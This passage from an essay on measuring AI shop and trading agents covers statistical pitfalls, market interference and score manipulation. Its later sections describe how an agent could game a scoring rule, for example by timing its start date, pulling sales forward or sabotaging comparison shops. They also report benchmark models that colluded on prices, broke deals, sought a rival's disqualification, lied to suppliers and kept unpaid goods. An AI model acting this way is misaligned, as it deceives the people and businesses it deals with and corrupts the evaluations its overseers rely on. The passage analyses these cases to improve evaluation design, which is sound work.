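| 100 | +18 points | 92% |

The last column is 1 − 0.975ⁿ for n agents. Agents built on similar models tend to hold similar stocks, so 100 of them may amount to far fewer independent tries. But the many prompts and settings that developers test and never publish also count as tries.

One remedy is to fix the rules before the test, including which agents take part, which measure is used and how large a lead is enough. With 20 agents, dividing the usual 5% threshold by 20 raises the alpha an agent needs from about 14 points to about 22. The other is to pick the winner on one period and test it once on a later, unseen period. Because only one agent takes the second test, the usual 5% threshold applies. Neither remedy makes skill easier to detect. Even at that threshold, an agent with a true alpha of 5 points would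 have only an 11% chance of passing a one-year test.

Galeone and colleagues let an automated system improve the research agent by trying one change at a time and keeping any that raised the pass rate by at least one point in a single run. The seven runs of the unchanged agent varied so much that a useless change would pass that test over 40% of the time. After several rounds, the agent's score had risen by 14 points on the questions used for development, but by 1.5 points on nine questions kept aside, with an interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

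When the same system tried to cut costs instead, its final version cost 34% as much as the original on the nine questions, with an interval from 22% to 58%. That saving is far larger than the 17% difference between identical runs. Galeone and colleagues wrote the rule for judging both results before they opened the test questions. They opened them only twice, because each further look would have made it more likely that a version would win by chance.

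## What if the agent picked the rising market or changed the comparison?

The methods so far treat drift as independent of the agent. But an agent that decides what to sell, where and when also decides which drift it is exposed to. It may enter a market that is about to boom, or change the results of the businesses it is compared with.

### Who gets the credit for a boom?

Suppose an agent opens a garden shop just before gardening becomes fashionable, and sales double at every garden shop in the country. Comparing the shop with other garden shops removes the effect of the boom, so the agent's measured contribution is zero. The owner might object that she would otherwise have sold phone accessories, whose sales hardly grew, and that she benefited from the boom only because the agent chose gardening. She is right about cause and effect. If the alternative was selling phone accessories, Y(0)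 doesn't include the boom, so the extra growth is part of the agent's contribution.

The usual reply is that the agent got lucky. A program that picked markets at random would sometimes pick gardening too, and would earn its owner just as much. Or the agent may favor risky markets. If it always enters the most volatile one, it will do very well in some years without any information about gardening.

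The two sides are arguing about different things, since a choice can cause a gain without being a good bet to repeat. Investors have a standard calculation that at least separates the choice of market from the work done inside it. Gary Brinson, Randolph Hood and Gilbert Beebower published it in *Determinants of Portfolio Performance* (1986), a study of pension funds. Write wᵢ for the share of its money that the agent puts in market i and rᵢ for its return there. Wᵢ is the share under the baseline plan, and Rᵢ is the market's average return. Then

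allocation = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ)Rᵢ

selection = Σ Wᵢ(rᵢ − Rᵢ)

interaction = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ)(rᵢ − Rᵢ)

and the three add up to the agent's return minus the baseline's. Here is an example with two markets and $100,000:

| | Garden goods | Phone accessories | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's plan: share of money | 50% | 50% | |
| Average seller's return | 20% | 4% | 12.0% |
| Agent: share of money | 80% | 20% | |
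| Agent's return | 18% | 9% | 16.2% |

The agent made $4,200 more than the owner's plan would have. Allocation added 4.8 points (0.3 × 20 − 0.3 × 4) and selection added 1.5, but interaction subtracted 2.1. The interaction is negative because the agent moved money into the market where it did worse than the average seller and out of the one where it did better. Many analysts include interaction in selection, which then becomes −0.6. Whether this agent looks good at running shops therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts interaction separately, and she should report which method she used.

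The 4.8 points are the relevant figure for an owner deciding whether to let the agent choose her markets, but if she is going to sell garden goods regardless, the relevant figure is the agent's record there, which is 2 points below average. If she would have put 80% into garden goods anyway, the allocation effect is zero and the agent lowered her result by 0.6 points.

### How many good choices rule out luck?

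Picking one rising market is weak evidence of skill. An agent that guesses which of two markets will do better is right half the time, and it will get eight or more out of ten picks right 5.5% of the time. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, it would need to make about 37 picks for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the 5% significance level, and about 150 picks if its true rate is 60%.

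No shop enters 150 markets, and the choices also have to be independent. Opening five Christmas shops in the same December is closer to one choice than to five. Counting correct picks can also mislead, since an agent that gains 2 points four times and then loses 20 is right 80% of the time but loses money. A better measure is the average allocation effect over all the choices, compared with a simple baseline such as always entering the market that grew fastest last quarter. The average can easily be negative, as it probably was for Wang's trading agents, which sold during the crash of 2020 and bought back late.

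A cheaper test is to record the agent's growth forecasts for 150 unrelated markets and check them six months later. This tests only forecasting, but if the agent can't tell which markets will grow, the owner has little reason to think it foresaw the gardening boom.

### When the agent takes its rivals' customers

An agent can also affect the comparison units, which is called interference. The synthetic control for the invented shop was the average of shops A and B, and it gave an estimate of $12,000 for the agent's contribution. Suppose that $3,000 of the agent's sales would otherwise have gone to A and another $3,000 to B. Revenues are in thousands of dollars.

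| | Month 4 as it happened | Month 4 without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 112 | 115 |
| Shop B | 124 | 127 |
| Average of A and B | 118 | 121 |
| Agent's shop | 130 | 121 |

The counterfactual is $121,000, so the contribution is $9,000. If sⱼ is the revenue the agent took from donor j, and wⱼ is that donor's weight, then

estimate = contribution + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ

12 = 9 + 3

Difference-in-differences has the same fault, and its estimate should have been $16,000 instead of $18,000. The estimate can also be too low. If the agent's advertisements make people think of buying gifts and some of those people go to A or B, those shops do better than they would have without the agent. A close match in the pre-period does not reveal either error, because the interference starts on the same day as the agent.

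Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of an agent changing the comparison group. Suppose 20 shops share a fixed number of customers, and ten of them, chosen at random, get an agent. Each of the ten gains $5,000 at the expense of the other ten, which lose $5,000 each. The experiment shows a difference of $10,000 per shop, though no shop gained more than $5,000, and if all 20 had agents, none would gain.

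In the earlier example, the owner is $9,000 better off, but A and B have lost $6,000 between them, so the three shops together took in only $3,000 more. The $9,000 matters to an owner choosing an agent, but an estimate of what such agents add to the economy should start from the $3,000.

In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this split in a simulated online marketplace where rival sellers adjust their own prices and advertising. They started two copies of the market from the same saved state and increased advertising in one. Sales credited to advertisements rose by 23% to 32%, but 84% of all the extra units sold were taken from competitors. Each additional advertising dollar returned only $0.53 in margin during the test.

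So of every 100 extra units sold, 84 came from rivals and 16 were new to the market. If four rivals had lost 21 units each, an evaluator who used them as the comparison group would have reported a gain of 121 rather than 100. Zeng and colleagues avoid this error because their second copy shows how much the rivals would have sold if left alone.

The 84% probably depends a lot on how the simulator works. Sellers can't affect the number of searches each week, so advertising can enlarge the market only by turning more of those searches into purchases. Real advertisements also reach people who weren't looking for anything. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the result holds in other simulated markets.

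### Can taking customers be good for the market?

Revenue figures don't show whether customers who switch sellers are better off. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated users choose repeatedly among AI models to answer factual questions. The users tended to go back to models that had answered correctly. Halfway through, Qwen3, which had the highest score on a standard test with the same questions, joined six other models. It won 36% of the traffic by serving users better, and all of that share came from the other six because market shares always add up to 100%. But the models' average test score, weighted by their share of the traffic, rose from about 28 to about 42.

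Kim and colleagues argue that evaluators should test models as competitors in a market, since ordinary benchmarks don't predict who wins customers. Their results also show a difficulty with doing so. In a second simulation Qwen3 was present from the start and DeepSeek V3.2 arrived late. The same seven models were competing in the second half of both simulations, yet the shares were very different:

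| Share of traffic in the second half | Qwen3 arrives late | Qwen3 present from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Kimi K2.5 got nearly twice as much traffic when its strongest rival arrived late. Some of this difference may be chance, since there were only ten users. But an agent's outcome score in a competitive market depends partly on its rivals and the order in which they arrive, so an evaluator has to hold both fixed before comparing two agents.

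### Why pay anyone relative to their rivals?

Economists have worked out much of this for human managers. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that judging people against others in the same position is useful because the others' results contain information about the shocks they all face. Competition itself has no value in his model. If the comparison shops' results contain no information about the agent's market, subtracting them only adds those shops' luck to the agent's score.

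Suppose shared shocks move monthly revenue with a standard deviation of $8,000, luck at the agent's shop adds $5,000, and luck at each comparison shop adds $10,000. The agent's raw revenue then has a standard deviation of about $9,400, from √(64 + 25). Subtracting a single comparison shop's revenue removes the shared shocks but adds that shop's luck, which replaces the 64 with 100 and raises the standard deviation to $11,200. Subtracting the average of four shops lowers it to $7,100. With a single shop, subtracting only 39% of its revenue works best and gives a standard deviation of $8,000. The 39% comes from the same formula as θ in CUPED.

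Companies often don't filter out shared shocks when they set executive pay, even when a lot of money depends on it. In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied whether chief executives are rewarded for luck, meaning changes they don't control, such as those in oil prices and exchange rates. Pay rose as much for a dollar of lucky profit as for any other dollar. Better-governed firms paid less for luck, which suggests that some executives were influencing their own pay. Firms may also have more innocent reasons to pay for luck, for example if rivals will pay more for an oil executive when oil is expensive.

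Relative pay has its own drawback, which Edward Lazear described in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). A worker whose pay depends on beating a colleague gains as much from lowering the colleague's output as from raising his own. Lazear therefore argued for smaller pay gaps where colleagues can reduce each other's output.

The synthetic control gives an agent the same incentive. Each dollar of harm to donor j raises the agent's score by wⱼ dollars. If a false complaint closes shop A for a week and costs it $20,000, the agent's score rises by $10,000, even if the agent sells no extra items.

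### What could an agent do if it knew the rule?

These incentives can matter even for an agent that isn't paid. It may be following an instruction to maximize the score, or its developer may have trained it on such scores or chosen it because it scored well.

The start date may be the easiest thing to exploit. Suppose the gap between the agent's shop and the comparison shops varies by chance with a standard deviation of $8,000 a month. If the agent can watch six months go by and arrange to be scored from the worst one, it deliberately produces an Ashenfelter's dip, with a starting month about $10,000 below normal on average. The shop then recovers by itself, and the difference-in-differences estimate includes that $10,000 recovery in the agent's contribution.

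A trading agent can earn its return from an exposure that the evaluator doesn't measure. For example, it could sell other investors protection against a crash, earning 3% in nine years out of ten and losing 30% in the tenth. It would show an alpha of about 3 points in most one-year tests, even though it would lose money over the decade.

An agent can also raise its score by moving later sales into the scoring period. If it sells discounted gift cards in the last week of December, or persuades regular customers to stock up, $10,000 of January's revenue may arrive before the scoring ends. The comparison shops don't do this, so the whole $10,000 counts as the agent's contribution.

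Some scoring rules openly encourage agents to tailor their behavior to the measure. The instructions in *Vending-Bench 2* tell the model that only its bank balance after one year counts, and that unrealized profits do not. Andon Labs included this to make the goal explicit. An agent trying to maximize that balance will then stop buying stock near the end and let the machine run empty. This is harmless in a simulation that is about to end, but it would leave a real business in poor shape.

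### Price floors on a simulated street

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in direct competition. Each runs its own vending machine at the same location, and they can email, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. These are the averages for three models, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Alone, six runs | In the Arena, four games | Change |
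|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Grok 4.7 beat Opus 5.5 by $1,302 when each worked alone but finished $164 behind it in the Arena. Four games are too few to say that the order really changed. Solo and competition scores are also easy to confuse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a competition, but that was its score for working alone.

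That July 2026 competition matched Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

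Suppose 90 people a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between machines when prices are equal. The competitive price in the first row below is invented.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $0 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $57.60 |
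| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $0 |

The price floor adds $16.50 a day to Sol's score if the evaluator scores profit, but nothing if she scores the lead over rivals, because the floor lifts everyone's profit equally and cancels out like any other shared shock. But scoring the lead exaggerates the gain from undercutting. When Sol breaks the deal, its profit rises by $38.10 and its lead rises by $57.60. Sol could also improve a relative score by getting Opus disqualified, without selling one more bottle. Relative scoring therefore weakens the motive to fix prices but strengthens the motive to harm rivals.

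The Arena scores agents on profit, and several models fixed prices. Futurism reported a cartel organized by Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies. Control over the competitor's costs would have let Fable 5 weaken it at any time.

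The scoring rule didn't determine how the models behaved. Opus 5.5 faced much the same incentives as Opus 5, considered collusion about thirty times, and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. But all three lied to suppliers, and Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Those goods raised its balance at a supplier's expense, so they count toward its contribution to the owner but add nothing to the market.

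The simulated management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never stepped in. Models might behave better where a regulator could fine them. We also can't learn from the Arena whether agents would tamper with a statistical baseline, since it doesn't score them against one.

### Making the comparison harder to change

The simplest way to protect against interference is to use comparison shops too far away to lose customers to the agent. These shops are a worse match, because another city has different weather and local events. An evaluator can run the analysis once with nearby shops and once with distant ones. If the agent's estimated contribution is $12,000 with nearby shops and $9,000 with distant ones, the agent may be taking customers from its neighbors, or the two areas may just have grown at different rates.

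Randomizing whole markets, as advertisers do with regions, deals with interference more directly. With enough towns, the evaluator could randomly assign agents to every shop in some towns, to one shop in others, and to none in the rest. Comparing total sales in the first and last groups shows how much widespread use adds to a market. The towns with one agent show how much a single owner gains and how much of that gain comes at her neighbors' expense. This design requires many towns and a lot of money, and an online shop that sells to the whole country can't be assigned to a single town.

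To limit manipulation, the evaluator can pick the start date at random, fix the comparison units and the formula beforehand, and hide them from the agent. An agent that doesn't know which shops are in the donor pool can't single them out. But an agent with two local rivals can guess who it is being compared with. If a developer trains an agent on these scores over many rounds, the agent can also learn to harm rivals without seeing the formula. So the evaluator still needs to check what happened to the comparison shops and disqualify results that came from sabotage or fraud.

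An evaluator can detect borrowed sales by continuing to measure after the agent has gone. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a product was out of stock for two weeks, and 59% of the lost sales were lost after it was back on the shelf, because it had slipped down the search results. In another, a seller cut prices by 20% for four weeks, and nearly half of the extra sales came after the discount had ended. An evaluator who stopped counting too early would have rated the agent that ran out of stock far too highly and the one that offered the discount too low.

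The discount might look worse with real customers. Someone who buys two chargers in a sale won't need one next month, but in the simulator, a purchase this week doesn't seem to reduce searches next week. This makes the simulator poorly suited to detecting sales that the discount only moved forward from later weeks.

Patience can matter just as much for advertising. In another comparison, Zeng and colleagues told the managers of one simulated company to accept early advertising losses and gave the managers of an identical company no such guidance. Over 26 weeks, the first company made $1,913 after advertising costs and the second lost $7. This was one pair of runs, and the figures leave out refunds and overheads.

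A benchmark could count the follow-up period in the score. After the agent's year in *Vending-Bench 2* ends, a fixed script could take over its machine, stock, suppliers and unpaid refunds for three more months. The agent's score would be the balance at the end of those three months.
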